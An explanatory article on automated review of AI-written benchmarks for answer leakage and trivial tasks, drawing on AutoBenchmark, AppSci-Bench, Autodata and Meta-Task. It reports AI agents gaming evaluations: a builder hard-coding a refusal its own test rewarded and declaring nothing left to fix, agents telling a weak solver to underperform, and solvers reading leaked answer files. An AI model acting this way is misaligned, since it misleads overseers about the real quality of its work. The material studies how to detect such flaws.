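# Automated review of machine-proposed benchmarks for leakage and triviality

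## Benchmarks written by machines and how they go wrong

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring method that researchers use to compare AI systems or to follow one system over time. Until recently, people wrote nearly all benchmarks. Now AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, write files and work through many steps without a person guiding each one, write them too. A machine-proposed benchmark is one that an agent has designed and written mostly by itself. That agent is the proposer, and any model or agent that attempts the tasks is a solver. In automated review, a second AI system, the reviewer agent, inspects the benchmark before people rely on its scores, and accepts it, rejects it or sends it back with a list of defects. The defects that matter most here are leakage, where the benchmark gives its answers away, and triviality, where the tasks are so easy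 to pass that the scores carry no information about the solvers.

### What a benchmark package contains

A benchmark for agents is more like software than an exam. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had agents write benchmarks in the format of Harbor, a framework for running agents inside containers (isolated computing environments). A Harbor package contains the environment, the instructions, the files the solver may read, a reference solution and the grading criteria. Many benchmarks also need test data that the solver never sees.

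An example benchmark, loosely modelled on SilentTrain Bench, which an agent wrote in that study, has ten tasks on silent training bugs. A silent training bug is a fault in a machine-learning model's training code that raises no error, so training finishes but the model is worse than it should be. In task 1, the solver gets a script that trains an image classifier but lacks the line that clears the gradients (the corrections to the model's weights) after each step, so old corrections are added to new ones. The classifier reaches 78% accuracy with this script and 90% with the correct one.

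The instructions are to find and fix the fault without changing the model or training it for longer. The solver can read the script, the log of the poor run and the training images, but not the test images. The reference solution is the proposer's own patch. The grader applies the solver's patch, retrains the classifier and passes the solver if accuracy on the hidden test images is at least 88%. In other benchmarks, the grader may be a test suite or another language model.

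The proposer makes all of these choices, including what counts as an ideal answer and how to give partial credit. A passing reference solution shows only that the task is solvable and that the grader accepts at least one right answer. It gives no evidence about whether the grader rejects wrong answers.

### Why agents write benchmarks

The most obvious reason to have machines write benchmarks is to save labour. A researcher who builds one by hand must decide what to measure, find source material, write the code that produces the problems and grades the answers, run it all, and fix whatever is broken or too easy. A software company that wants to know how well coding agents handle its private code must repeat that work for every team, because public benchmarks do not cover its internal frameworks. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that built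 benchmarks for five groups of developers, using tasks drawn from code changes that engineers had already merged. Private code is also a useful source of tasks because public models are unlikely to have seen the solutions in training.

Existing benchmarks also become less useful over time. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that the top agents now score near the maximum on many of them, often too close together to be statistically distinguishable. Building each replacement takes the same labour again.

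Agents write tasks for training as well as for measurement. Li and colleagues describe a setup in which a model explores a set of tools and writes tasks, each with an instruction, a checking function, a solution and some failure cases. The same model then trains on those tasks by reinforcement learning, which gives it a reward to learn from for each attempt. The checking function's output is the reward, so a function that passes bad answers trains the model to produce them.

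Finally, an agent that builds software may write its own evaluation to check whether its latest version beats the previous one. Such a test can determine which version of a product goes to the customer, even if nobody outside the project ever sees it.

### Leakage, contamination, triviality and discriminating power

Evaluation leakage occurs when a solver, or a method that the solver trains, gets information about the test answers that it should not have. In the silent-bug benchmark, the proposer might leave its own patch in a folder that the solver can open, or put some of the hidden test images among the training images. Leaks are often more mundane than these. Li and colleagues reproduce a reviewer model's critique of a machine-proposed benchmark on exchanges between authors and peer reviewers. A file that should have contained only a table also included a note that two requested models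 were missing from the table. The benchmark was meant to test whether solvers could spot such gaps, so the note gave away the answer.

Contamination is leakage through training data, where the test items or their answers appeared in the text a model learned from. Another critique in the same study concerned two training-bug tasks, one of them the missing gradient reset of task 1. The reviewer model described both as classic pitfalls with answers on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, and wrote that the solvers had probably memorised them. One solver scored 1.0 and the other between 0.875 and 1.0, but these scores don't confirm memorisation, because competent debugging would also produce high scores. Recall is also hard to separate from skill, since any working engineer knows about gradient resets and knowing the common faults is part of debugging. But a solver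 can pass such a task by recall alone, so passing doesn't show that it could diagnose a fault nobody has written up.

The term "contamination" has recently been used more broadly. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, uses "search-time contamination" for cases in which an agent finds the answer on the live web during the test. Under the definitions used here, this is leakage rather than contamination, because the problem isn't in the training data. It can inflate scores even on a benchmark that was clean when it was released.

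A task is trivial if a solver can pass it without the skill that the task is supposed to measure. Suppose the grader of task 1 only checked that the script ran to the end and printed an accuracy. The faulty script already does that, so a solver that changed nothing would pass. A solver that does nothing is called a null agent, and its score is a quick test for triviality. A task with a simple bug that the solver must still find and repair is easy but not trivial, and a benchmark may have good reason to include a few such tasks.

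Discriminating power is how well the scores separate solvers, or methods, that differ in ability. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, a study of language models as benchmark designers, measure it with two quantities from the theory of educational testing. The difficulty of item i is the share of a panel of solvers A that answer it correctly:

p(i) = (1/|A|) × Σ c(a,i), summed over the solvers a in A,

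where c(a,i) is 1 if solver a gets item i right and 0 if not. (A high value therefore means an easy item.) The discrimination of item i is the correlation, across the panel, between c(a,i) and each solver's score on all the other items. If the strong solvers repair bug 4 and the weak ones fail, bug 4 has high discrimination. If everybody repairs bug 1, then p = 1, nothing varies, and the item cannot help to rank anyone. A bug that only the weakest solver "repairs" has negative discrimination, and the first thing to suspect is a mistake in the grader.

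A benchmark of trivial tasks may barely distinguish between models of different strength. Shahidi and colleagues built a deliberately bad benchmark of 57 coding tasks, each based on a change of at most five lines in a single file. They ran four Claude models of different strength on it. The models passed between 91% and 95% of the tasks, and any two models had different results on at most three tasks.

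A leaked answer, a memorised bug and a grader that passes everything all push scores towards the maximum, so the score alone doesn't show which defect is present. A benchmark can also have one defect without the others. Ten sound, leak-free tasks may still fail to rank two similar solvers, since each task is worth ten points and one lucky run can reverse the order. And a leak can separate solvers of equal ability. If the proposer's patch is left in a forgotten folder, solvers that list the folder's contents will beat those that don't, and the ranking will look valid.

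### Self-written evaluations in AppSci-Bench

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest count of how often machine-written tests are too easy. The study, from the company Uniphore, was designed to measure how well language models build AI agents for businesses. A model acting as builder interviews a simulated business user, explores the customer's data and tools, and writes a working system. The seven jobs include checking supplier invoices, reviewing contracts and answering a bank's customers. The researchers score each submitted system on cases the builder never saw.

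In one version of the set-up, the builder also writes an internal evaluation with test samples, metrics and scoring scripts. It then alternates between measuring its system and revising it until the internal score is near its maximum or the budget runs out. Seven models each attempted each job three times, and 132 of those builds left a record of an internal evaluation. In 86 of them (65%), the system scored at least 0.99 on its builder's evaluation, after an average of 2.5 rounds of measurement. In 26 builds it did so in the first round, before any revision, which left the builder with nothing to improve against. The median evaluation had 7.5 samples.

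| Builder | Builds reaching 0.99 on their own evaluation | In the first round | Samples per evaluation | Mean held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 of 21 | 5 | 12 | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17 of 21 | 10 | 8 | 53.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 of 21 | 7 | 10 | 51.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 19 | 3 | 8 | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 of 21 | 0 | 6 | 24.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 of 19 | 1 | 5 | 10.4% |
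| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 of 10 | 0 | 2 | 4.9% |

A near-perfect internal score could in principle mean that the builder had done an excellent job. The last column makes that hard to believe. GPT-5.5's systems reached the top of their own tests more often than any other model's, and on the held-out cases they averaged 24.4%. (That average counts a build with no usable system as zero, so it is a little harsher than the internal figures.)

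For Claude Opus 4.8, the researchers also compared the two scores revision by revision. They excluded builds that had nothing to improve after the first measurement, leaving 13 builds and 24 revisions. On average, the self-graded score rose by 16.9 points per build and the held-out score by 3.2. In one revision, on the invoice job, the self-graded score rose by 54.9 points and the held-out score did not change. The internal tests still had some value, since the two scores moved in the same direction in ten of the 11 revisions where both changed. In another six revisions, only the self-graded score rose, so the builder adopted changes that had no measurable benefit.

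Some of that gap would probably appear even with well-made tests. The builder keeps a revision only if the self-grade goes up, and with about eight samples a rise is sometimes luck. The two scores also come from different samples and different metrics, so 16.9 and 3.2 are not directly comparable.

In one of GPT-5.5's attempts at the banking job, the builder assumed that its system could not look customers up by email or name, although the bank's tools included both functions. One of its five test scenarios therefore rewarded the system for demanding an internal customer number, and the builder hard-coded a refusal for customers who offered anything else. The internal score rose from 0.785 to 0.976 to 1.0, and the optimiser reported that there was nothing left to fix. The system succeeded in 5 of 97 held-out cases, and it used the hard-coded refusal in at least two of the failures. The answer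 key was wrong, though no answer had leaked, and it made the scenario trivial in the strict sense because a system could pass by declining to do the work.

The 5 out of 97 result was on banking, the hardest of the seven jobs. Two human participants using an AI coding assistant scored only 9% and 21% on it. Srivastava and colleagues do not claim that the refusal accounts for all of the points the system lost, but the case shows that a system can get a perfect internal score and still hardly work.

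Part of the cause is that the builder cannot test for requirements it never learned about. The simulated user reveals specifics only when the builder asks, and Claude Opus 5, the best model on this measure, obtained only 65% of the relevant requirements, compared with 83% for the human participants.

These results may not fully carry over to benchmarks proper, because the evaluations were by-products of engineering work. The builder had at most three hours for the whole job, nobody meant to publish the tests, and an easy test let the builder finish sooner. A proposer whose only task is to write a good benchmark might take more care. The figures bear on triviality and discriminating power but hardly at all on leakage, because the study's automated leak scanner guarded the held-out cases against the builders and did not examine the tests that the builders wrote. The figures also do not prove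 that self-testing is useless. Switching the self-testing stage on or off had no detectable effect on held-out scores for the three models compared, but with three builds per condition, an effect of 15 points in either direction remains possible for Opus 4.8.

In the study by Zheng and colleagues, six mostly small models from 2025 wrote most of some 16,700 questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and social reasoning. Automatic checks rejected between 3.5% and 14.1% of each designer's questions, for reasons such as ambiguity or a wrong answer key. Skill at answering questions was only weakly correlated with skill at designing them (a rank correlation of about 0.37), so a stronger model won't necessarily write a better test. Designers with more broken questions also tended to write questions that were worse at separating strong models from weak ones (a correlation of about −0.62).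 However, that figure is based on only six designers and depends heavily on GPT-5 mini, which did best on both measures. Without it, the correlation is about −0.15. On longer tasks, an agent running without human direction in Li and colleagues' AutoBenchmark framework produced a benchmark that solvers had nearly saturated.

People make these mistakes too. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* examined the logs of CORE-Bench Hard, a human-made benchmark on reproducing published research, and found 15 tasks with errors and 20 with shortcuts that an agent could exploit. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) cites an audit that found flawed outcome checks in seven of ten agent benchmarks. Leaks and trivial tasks are therefore not unique to machine-written benchmarks, and the studies above do not directly compare human and machine error rates. People who write tasks by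 hand do at least read every one. Automatic generation removes manual curation and the quality control that came with it, as *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) points out.

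## How a reviewer fits into the loop that builds a benchmark

In automated review, a second model does the job of the person who used to read every task. The reviewer can work before any solver has tried the benchmark, after the solvers have run, or once at the end, to filter the finished tasks. Li and colleagues at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, published a framework called AutoBenchmark in October 2026 that uses reviewer agents both before and after the solver runs. The reviewers' verdicts help determine which version of the benchmark the proposer revises next.

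### One iteration of AutoBenchmark

A run has ten iterations, each of which produces a complete benchmark of ten tasks. The proposer is Muse Spark 1.1, a language model from Meta, working with a terminal and a file editor. Its brief contains general rules and, in some runs, directions from a human researcher. It selects a capability to measure, compares at least three different designs, saves copies of the sources it relies on and writes the task packages. It cannot run the solvers, the judges or its own tasks, so feedback on earlier iterations is its only evidence of how hard the tasks are.

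The package must pass three checks before any solver sees it:

1. A program inspects the files. The proposer must have left the fixed parts of the grading software untouched, for example, and it may not use required phrases as grading criteria.
2. From the second iteration on, a model compares the new version with the one it came from and looks at every material change to the files that solvers can read. It asks whether an independent author who had never seen the solvers' answers and scores would still make the change.
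3. The framework runs the proposer's own reference solution in the real environment and grades it with the real grader. The solution must score at least 0.9 out of 1.

The second check blocks one way that answers can leak into a benchmark during revision. By then the proposer has read the solvers' answers and the marks for each criterion, so clarifying the instructions could reveal part of the answer. To pass, a change therefore needs support at an exact location in one of the saved sources, even if it would make an observed error less likely.

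Meeting the 0.9 threshold shows only that the tasks are solvable and that the grader accepts the intended answer. It doesn't detect leaks, since a package with the answer in an open folder passes easily. When a package fails any of the three checks, a new session of the proposer gets a report on the defect and may repair only that defect. It has at most ten attempts per iteration.

Muse Spark itself then attempts all ten tasks, as does Muse Glimmer, a much weaker model with 30 billion parameters. Each solver gets one attempt of up to 24 hours per task. A grading model compares each answer with a private reference answer, marks each criterion separately and takes a weighted mean. Each solver's score for an iteration is its average over the ten tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. Two held-out solvers show whether the difficulty is specific to the models in the loop. Nemotron, a 30-billion-parameter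 model from Nvidia, runs after every iteration, and Claude Opus 5 runs only on the loop's final selected version.

Five judges then review the benchmark, and the loop accepts a version only if all five pass it. The next iteration starts from the accepted version with the lowest Muse Spark score, which may not be the most recent. If the judges have accepted nothing yet, the proposer continues from the latest version, with instructions to repair it. At the end of the run, the loop picks the final benchmark by the same rule, but never picks a version that failed a judge.

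The loop includes judges because a low score can result from a hard task, but also from a broken task, a missing file or a grader that marks right answers wrong. A proposer that only had to lower scores could make the tasks impossible.

### What the five judges check

Each judge is a separate session of Muse Spark, the same model that wrote the benchmark and attempted it, and each applies one criterion.

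| Judge | Condition for a pass |
|---|---|
| Construct validity | The benchmark measures the capability that its specification claims, "not an incidental proxy or an evaluator quirk" |
| Correctness | The tasks, reference answers, grading criteria and score calculation are "internally correct and free of leakage", and the results are reproducible |
| Feasibility | "A genuinely stronger research agent could solve the benchmark" using what comes with it; difficulty from missing evidence, impossible requirements or circular evaluation means a fail |
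| Usefulness | "Progress would transfer to meaningful scientific work" or would be good evidence of what research agents can do |
| Overall | The benchmark as a whole has "no serious red flags" and is a credible design for publication at its present size |

Only one of the five criteria, correctness, mentions leakage, and none covers whether the tasks are too easy or whether the scores separate one solver from another. A trivial task could fail on construct validity if a solver can pass it without the skill it is meant to measure. But ten sound, easy tasks can satisfy every judge. The framework leaves difficulty to the solver scores and the rule of preferring the lowest score.

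Each judge gets the brief, the specification, the saved sources, the full package, a report on the earlier checks and the record of the solver runs. No judge sees another's verdict. Each judge must cite at least three specific files or passages, name at least one strength and one weakness, and list the required fixes if the verdict is a fail. The judge must also state whether the fault lies in the benchmark or in the software around it.

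A judge must treat the proposer's account of its sources as unproven until the saved files support it, and may not search the web to fill a gap. Any claim the judge cannot check inside the package counts against the benchmark. The proposer gets the wording of all five criteria in advance. After each iteration, it also gets the verdicts and the answers and marks of the two solvers in the loop, but it never gets the results of Nemotron or Claude Opus 5.

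### What the judges found

The specification for the benchmark with the leaked note about missing models, described earlier, predicted solver scores below 0.6, but the solvers scored at the maximum. Tasks that were too easy would have given the same result, but the proposer would then have had to redesign them instead of deleting a few notes.

The judge had the scores and the files, and it could point to line 12 of one file. It concluded that "leaked notes replace multi-hop reasoning over hidden logs", meaning that solvers no longer had to piece the answer together from several places. It added that the tasks would be a "fundamentally different difficulty" without the notes, so the existing scores did not show how solvers would perform on a repaired version.

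The judge that called two training-bug tasks "likely memorized" had weaker evidence. One task involved the missing gradient reset. The other involved a data-loading option that discards an incomplete final batch, which leaves nothing to train on if the dataset is smaller than one batch. The judge could not see the solvers' training data or search the web, so its claim rests on the judge model's own estimate of how well known each bug is. The proposer can still respond by choosing bugs that fewer people have written about.

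A third critique concerned a source that the proposer had listed as a chapter on confounding from a causal inference textbook. The saved file was the home page of a school of public health. The judge confirmed this by comparing the file with the home page and finding them identical byte for byte. Solver scores could not have exposed the error, because a benchmark with a fictitious source can be easy or hard.

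Li and colleagues print an example task that suggests some leaks are harder to spot than a stray note. It comes from Graveyard Bench, which tests whether solvers recognise research ideas that the evidence has already refuted. The solver reads a large randomised trial of lockable pesticide boxes, meant to prevent self-poisoning in rural Sri Lanka, and classifies the idea as refuted (the correct answer), still viable or inconclusive. But according to the instructions, a plausible mechanism "does NOT outweigh a large well-powered null RCT" (a randomised trial that found no effect), and the solver must explain why the control group makes the "null interpretable as ineffective". A solver could pick the right category from the instructions without opening the trial.

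The category carries about a quarter of the marks, and much of the rest depends on figures from the trial, so the task as a whole is not trivial. The example shows the kind of wording a correctness judge would have to notice, in which the question points to the answer even though no file contains it. The paper does not identify the task's iteration, so the example does not prove that the judges let a leak through.

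### What review and human direction each contributed

Li and colleagues varied how much guidance a human researcher gave the proposer. In the autonomous run, the proposer got only the general rules and chose its own subject. In other runs, a person either stated the aim in one sentence or wrote a detailed specification and supplied a curated collection of sources. The scores below are for the version each run finally selected, and a lower score means a harder benchmark.

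| Benchmark | Human direction | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron (held out) | Claude Opus 5 (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own choice | None | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98.0 |
| Rebuttal Bench | One sentence | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench | Detailed | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |
| SilentTrain Bench | Detailed, no advice during the run | 88.1 | 85.6 | 83.8 | – |
| SilentTrain Bench | Detailed, with advice during the run | 64.2 | 54.2 | 48.8 | – |

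Review was most clearly useful for rejecting bad iterations. In the autonomous run, the first three iterations all scored 100.0 on Muse Spark, so the judges' verdicts were the only sign that the benchmark was improving. The judges rejected all three, but the first failed on all five criteria and the third on only two. The fourth iteration was the first to pass.

These rejections probably had little effect on which version was selected. That version scored 90, so choosing by score alone would also have favored it over the first three. The judges' approval did not make the benchmark hard. Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 on a benchmark that had passed every judge, so a better model could hardly score higher.

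One rejection in the detailed Rebuttal Bench run changed the course of the loop. Rebuttal Bench asks solvers to judge whether authors' replies resolve the weaknesses that peer reviewers raised. Its fifth iteration scored 47.4 on Muse Spark, the lowest so far, and would have become the starting point for the sixth. The feasibility judge failed it, which implies that at least part of the difficulty was unfair by that judge's assessment. The loop went back to the third iteration, and the eighth scored 43.5 and passed all five judges. It is unknown whether the final benchmark would have been worse without the review, because the judges were active in every run.

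Human direction had a much larger effect on difficulty. For Rebuttal Bench, the fairest comparison is between the one-sentence and detailed versions, because they share a subject. Muse Spark's score fell from 84.4 on the one-sentence version to 43.5 on the detailed one, and Claude Opus 5's fell from 83.1 to 65.9. The contrast with the autonomous run is larger for Opus 5 but less informative, because the agent had chosen another subject and Li and colleagues ran that condition only once. They also provided the detailed specification and the curated sources together, so the experiment does not show which mattered more.

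The effect was smaller on Graveyard Bench, at least for the strongest solver. With detailed direction, Nemotron's score fell from 75.4 to 52, but Claude Opus 5's fell only from 90.7 to 84.4. A benchmark can be hard for the models that helped shape it and for a small held-out model but still be mostly easy for a frontier model.

SilentTrain Bench gives the cleanest separation of the two contributions. The run began with a detailed specification, but after five iterations Muse Spark was still scoring above 92. The researchers then split the run in two. One branch continued alone. In the other, a person gave three pieces of advice:

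- Give the solver a job that takes several hours.
- Build the environment from complete source files instead of excerpts.
- Grade the repaired code by running tests against the original faulty behaviour.

Both branches had the same proposer, subject, sources and review. Solvers ended up scoring 24 to 35 points lower in the branch with advice. This is one split of one run, so chance may account for some of the gap, but the gap is large for all three solvers. The advice changed how the tasks worked. It did not address what to measure or point out a leak. In the other branch, the proposer received scores and verdicts for another five iterations but did not produce a comparably hard benchmark.

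### Filters in task factories

Systems that generate thousands of tasks, usually for training, tend to use a simpler form of review, in which they produce more tasks than they need and discard the bad ones. The filter can be strict because losing a good task does little harm. It also doesn't have to provide feedback on how to fix a bad one.

In the simplest arrangement, the reviewer reads finished tasks without seeing any solver results. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a model for machine-learning engineering and the collection of tasks behind it. An automated pipeline builds the tasks from material such as competitions and datasets from Kaggle, a data-science contest site. In each task, a solver trains a model and submits predictions for hidden test data. Programs first check that the necessary files exist and that the scoring script works on a sample submission. A language model then reads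 the task description, the script that split the data, the sizes of the training and test sets, and sample rows from the public and hidden data.

This judge scores each task on five criteria: task validity, data sufficiency, use of the raw material, task complexity and data quality. The faults it should find include targets that a trivial rule could predict and leakage of test data. It then labels the task "recommended", "conditional" or "not recommended", and the collection keeps only recommended tasks, so doubtful tasks are dropped along with bad ones. The judge might notice, for example, that a column in the sample rows repeats the label under another name, but it has no solver score to check that suspicion against. The final collection has 5,758 tasks, but the rejection rate can't be calculated from that number alone.

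Solver scores can be part of the filter too. In *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote questions about computer-science papers, each with a passage of context, a reference answer and a marking scheme. A verifier model checked for context leakage, where the passage gives the answer away, and assessed the marking scheme's coverage and the question's quality. Then a small model and a large one each answered the question three times. The loop accepted a question only if the large model averaged at least 0.65, the small model stayed below 0.5 and the gap was at least 20 percentage points. After a rejection, the agent received the reason and tried a different angle.

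Most rejections during this loop were about difficulty. The agent needed 6.6 rounds on average to produce an accepted question. In an analysis of 880 rounds before acceptance, 80% of the failures were questions too easy for the small model, and 13% were questions the large model could not reliably answer. The verifier's rejections make up at most 7% of these failures, and the count may not include them at all.

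The verifier then checked the accepted questions again and cut them from about 2,800 to 1,300. It removed questions for leaked references to the specific paper, contexts that were too short, and badly formed marking schemes. Kulikov and colleagues do not break the total down by reason, so the share with leaks is unknown. All of the removed questions had separated a strong model from a weak one by a wide margin, so good separation does not guarantee that a question is sound, at least by this verifier's standards.

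In the same study, a program rewrote the agent's instructions over 233 rounds, keeping the changes that worked. One resulting rule was a self-test for leaks: "Could someone answer the question by rephrasing sentences from the context?" The share of questions that met the targets for the two solvers rose from 62.1% to 79.6%. The rise doesn't show that the self-test prevented leaks, because several other rules also changed and the targets concern solver scores, not leakage. Kulikov and colleagues also caught agents widening the gap between the solvers' scores by instructing the weak solver to be weak. AutoBenchmark's proposer can't do this because it has no access to the solvers.

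A reviewer can also read what the solvers did. In *Meta-Task*, Pan, He and colleagues (2026) had an agent write about 15,000 command-line tasks. They instructed the agent to reread each task from the solver's point of view and check that it did not reveal the solution. A model stronger than the ones being trained then made 14,040 attempts, of which 5,004 passed the tests. A judge read the full record of each passing attempt, including every command and its output, and kept 3,221, discarding about 36%.

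The judge looked for attempts in which the solver had taken the answer from its surroundings, for example by opening a file called "expected_output", running a script that already did the job, or reading a comment that named the bug and its fix. Its instructions distinguish files that contain the answer from files that contain only raw data the solver must still work through. The judge also discarded attempts with invented results, endless repetition or too little work to learn from, so 36% is not the proportion of tasks with leaks.

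Pan and colleagues chose to review attempts because a judge that saw only fragments of code raised false alarms and missed real problems. A 32-billion-parameter model that they trained on all 5,004 successful attempts solved 28.5% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public benchmark of command-line work. When they trained it on only the 3,221 attempts that passed the judge's review, it solved 31.8%. This supports using the judge to filter training data, but it is only indirect evidence about leaks because the filter also removed short and unproductive attempts.

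| System | What the reviewer sees | When it acts | What it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBenchmark (Li and colleagues) | The full package, its sources and the solver runs | After the solvers, in every iteration | At least 3 of the 10 iterations in the autonomous run |
| *Frontis-MA1* | Description, data script, sample rows and the scoring check | Once, on the finished task | Share unknown; 5,758 tasks kept |
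| Autodata (Kulikov and colleagues) | The question, its context and the marking scheme | Before the solvers, and again at the end | About 54% of accepted questions at the end |
| Meta-Task (Pan and colleagues) | The full record of each successful attempt | After the solvers | About 36% of successful attempts |

These percentages have different denominators, so comparing them does not show which reviewer is stricter. It also matters whether a reviewer rejects an attempt or the whole task. Meta-Task's judge discards only the attempt, which is enough for training data, but in a benchmark the next solver could still open the exposed file. An attempt also reveals a leak only if the solver used it, so reviewing attempts would miss a forgotten answer file that no solver opened. A reviewer that reads the package can find that file before any solver does, but may not be able to tell whether a suspicious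 comment would help a solver. AutoBenchmark's judges see both the package and the attempts, but every solver must run on every task before the review begins.

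## Checking for leaked answers and test data

Answers can leak out of a benchmark in several ways, and a reviewer needs a separate check for each because a check for one kind of leak usually misses the others. For example, a search for answer files won't find a test image that is also in the training set.

| Route | What the reviewer inspects | Test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in files the solver can read | Instructions, data files, comments, old logs | Search for the reference answers and telltale words, then read each hit | Hints in ordinary language |
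| A readable grader or answer cache | Folder permissions, network addresses, leftover output | Try to open the grader with the solver's permissions | Access that opens up later in the run |
| Overlap between training and test data | The data and the script that splits it | Compare file hashes, look for near-duplicates, compare group labels such as patient numbers | Related items with no common label |
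| Test scores used for tuning or selection | Run logs and calls to the grader | Count the test evaluations, or swap the test scores and see whether the choice changes | Runs missing from the logs |
| Items memorised in pretraining | The training corpus if it is open, otherwise the solver's behaviour | Search the corpus by meaning, or compare each item with reworded versions | Solutions learned from a different wording |

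All five could occur in task 1 of the silent-bug benchmark, including the exposed patch, the misplaced test images and the memorised bug described earlier. The solver might also be able to read the labels of the hidden test images in a grader folder or in an answer cache, which is a stored copy of answers or grading results from an earlier run. Finally, the grader might return a test accuracy after every submission, letting the solver try fifty patches and keep the best one.

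A solver can benefit from overlapping data or repeated test scores without acting dishonestly, so checking the logs for suspicious behaviour won't reliably catch these leaks.

### Searching the solver's environment

The most direct check is to start the environment with the solver's permissions, list the files and try to open the reference solution, the grader and the test labels. A readable grader is a leak if it lists the labels of the hidden test images, for example, but not if it reveals only that the pass mark is 88%. Test suites are harder to judge, because a solver that can read the tests can write code that does nothing except pass them.

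In AppSci-Bench, Srivastava and colleagues tried to make such leaks impossible before searching for them. The builder works in a container without the evaluation cases or the grading code. Its copy of the customer's data omits every record used in an evaluation case, except in one job where both phases share the records and only the questions are secret. The builder also gets a shortened task specification. A program copies only approved fields into it and aborts the run if the result still contains a forbidden marker.

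The evaluation environment takes over the builder's network address, so a program the builder left running in the background could read the test data as soon as they appeared. The framework therefore shuts down the builder's container before it starts the evaluation environment. A reviewer that inspected the files only at the start of a run would miss this kind of leak.

Each job must then pass a leak check before any scored run. A program searches everything the builder could see in a trial run, including the files, the record of model calls and the event log. It looks for strings that suggest a privileged file, a pointer to the evaluation data or leaked context. The researchers deliberately set it to flag too much, and a person reads each match in context.

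The scanner produced 348 hits over the seven jobs, about 50 per job, and human review found no real leak. One phrase that triggered it was "ground truth", which the builders also used for test cases they had made up themselves. Most useful search terms are similarly ambiguous. For example, a file called "expected_output" may hold the answers or be an empty file that the solver has to fill.

The scanner's precision in this check was therefore zero, which is tolerable if someone has time to read the 348 flagged passages. Its recall is unknown because there were no confirmed leaks. Researchers could measure recall by planting a few answers in the workspace and counting how many the scanner flags.

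A string search also finds only the words someone thought to search for. The leaked note about missing models in AutoBenchmark was an ordinary remark in a data file, so a search for "answer" or "solution" would probably have missed it. A reviewer agent can do the reading that people did for AppSci-Bench and look for passages that give away an answer without using the expected words.

### Finding copies and paraphrases

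The simplest way to find test items among the training data is to compare file hashes, which are short codes calculated from each file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes, so a program can compare millions of them quickly with almost no false alarms. But resaving an image at a slightly different quality changes its hash completely.

Near-duplicate search finds items that match except for small differences. For text, a program can count the short word sequences two items share and flag pairs above a threshold. This finds copies of a question with a changed number or a missing sentence. It also flags pairs that share only a standard introduction, so someone still has to read the flagged pairs.

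Paraphrases are harder. "Return the maximum element of a list of integers" and "find the largest number in an array" describe the same exercise in almost completely different words. Di, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *TRACER*, built a search for such cases, which compares the tasks in a coding benchmark with those in an open training dataset. It has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites every task description in a standard format.
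2. An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that a program can score how similar two descriptions are. Pairs with very low scores count as unrelated, and those with very high scores as duplicates.
3. A language model reads the pairs in between and classifies them as functionally identical, nearly identical, similar only in their logic, or unrelated.
4. A final filter removes trivial exercises, such as computing an average, because these appear in almost every programming course.

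TRACER had an F1 score of 0.92 at separating overlapping from unrelated pairs, measured on 540 pairs that two of the researchers had labelled by hand. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) It beat three older methods, including one that matched words, by 42% to 217%.

The test probably makes TRACER look better than it is, for two reasons. Di and colleagues drew all the pairs from a pool that an embedding model had already marked as similar, and TRACER uses the same model in its second step, so the test left out any overlap that the model missed. They also counted pairs with only similar logic as contaminated. These make up 128 of the 265 positive cases, and a word-matching program is unlikely to find them.

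Whether similar logic counts as contamination is also debatable. In one of the examples, the training task is to print the longest string in a list, and the benchmark task adds a rule for breaking ties. A model that learns from the first and solves the second has arguably learned to program. With TRACER's separate categories, a reviewer can reject a functionally identical task and accept one that only needs a familiar method.

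### Reading the code that prepares the data

Many leaks between training and test data come from the code that prepares the data. *MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) described an early checker for such leaks. The checker is part of a Google Cloud agent, also called MLE-STAR, that enters machine-learning competitions by writing and improving a training script. Before each script runs, the agent extracts the block that prepares the data, and a language model checks it for leaks. If the model finds one, it writes a corrected block, which replaces the original.

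In one example, the script had joined the training and test data and filled gaps in columns such as age with the median of the combined table, which leaked some information about the test set into the training data. The checker rewrote the block to calculate the statistics from the training data and then apply them to the test data. A leak like this often has little effect, because adding more rows of the same kind hardly changes the median of a large column.

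Another leak was much more damaging. In a competition to predict which passengers of a fictional spaceship had been transported to another dimension, the agent built input features from the column it was supposed to predict. With the checker switched off, the agent's refinements raised accuracy on the validation data (data set aside for comparing versions) from 0.819 to 0.868, but accuracy on the test data, where the column was missing, fell from 0.803 to 0.734. The agent keeps whatever raises the validation score, so it will tend to keep any leak it introduces. This is a single competition, so it shows how much harm a leak can do but not how often the checker would catch one.

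A conventional program can recognise some of these faults without a language model. AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues (2025), in *LeakageDetector*, presented a plugin for a code editor that uses static analysis, which means that it examines the code without running it. It looks for three patterns:

- Overlap leakage, where the training and test sets have data in common, for example because the script resampled the data before splitting them.
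- Preprocessing leakage, where the script transforms the training and test data together, as in the example of the median.
- Multi-test leakage, where the script uses the same test data for several evaluations.

The plugin analyses one file at a time, but benchmark packages often split the data in one file and train the model in another. AlOmar and colleagues relied on earlier accuracy results for the analysis tool inside the plugin and did not measure the plugin's own accuracy.

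They also give an example that no such pattern covers, in which a model must predict people's yearly salaries and one of the input columns is their monthly salary. Even if the code is flawless, with a clean split and no repeated tests, the answer is still in the data. A reviewer has to know what the columns mean to see the problem, which gives a language model an advantage over static analysis.

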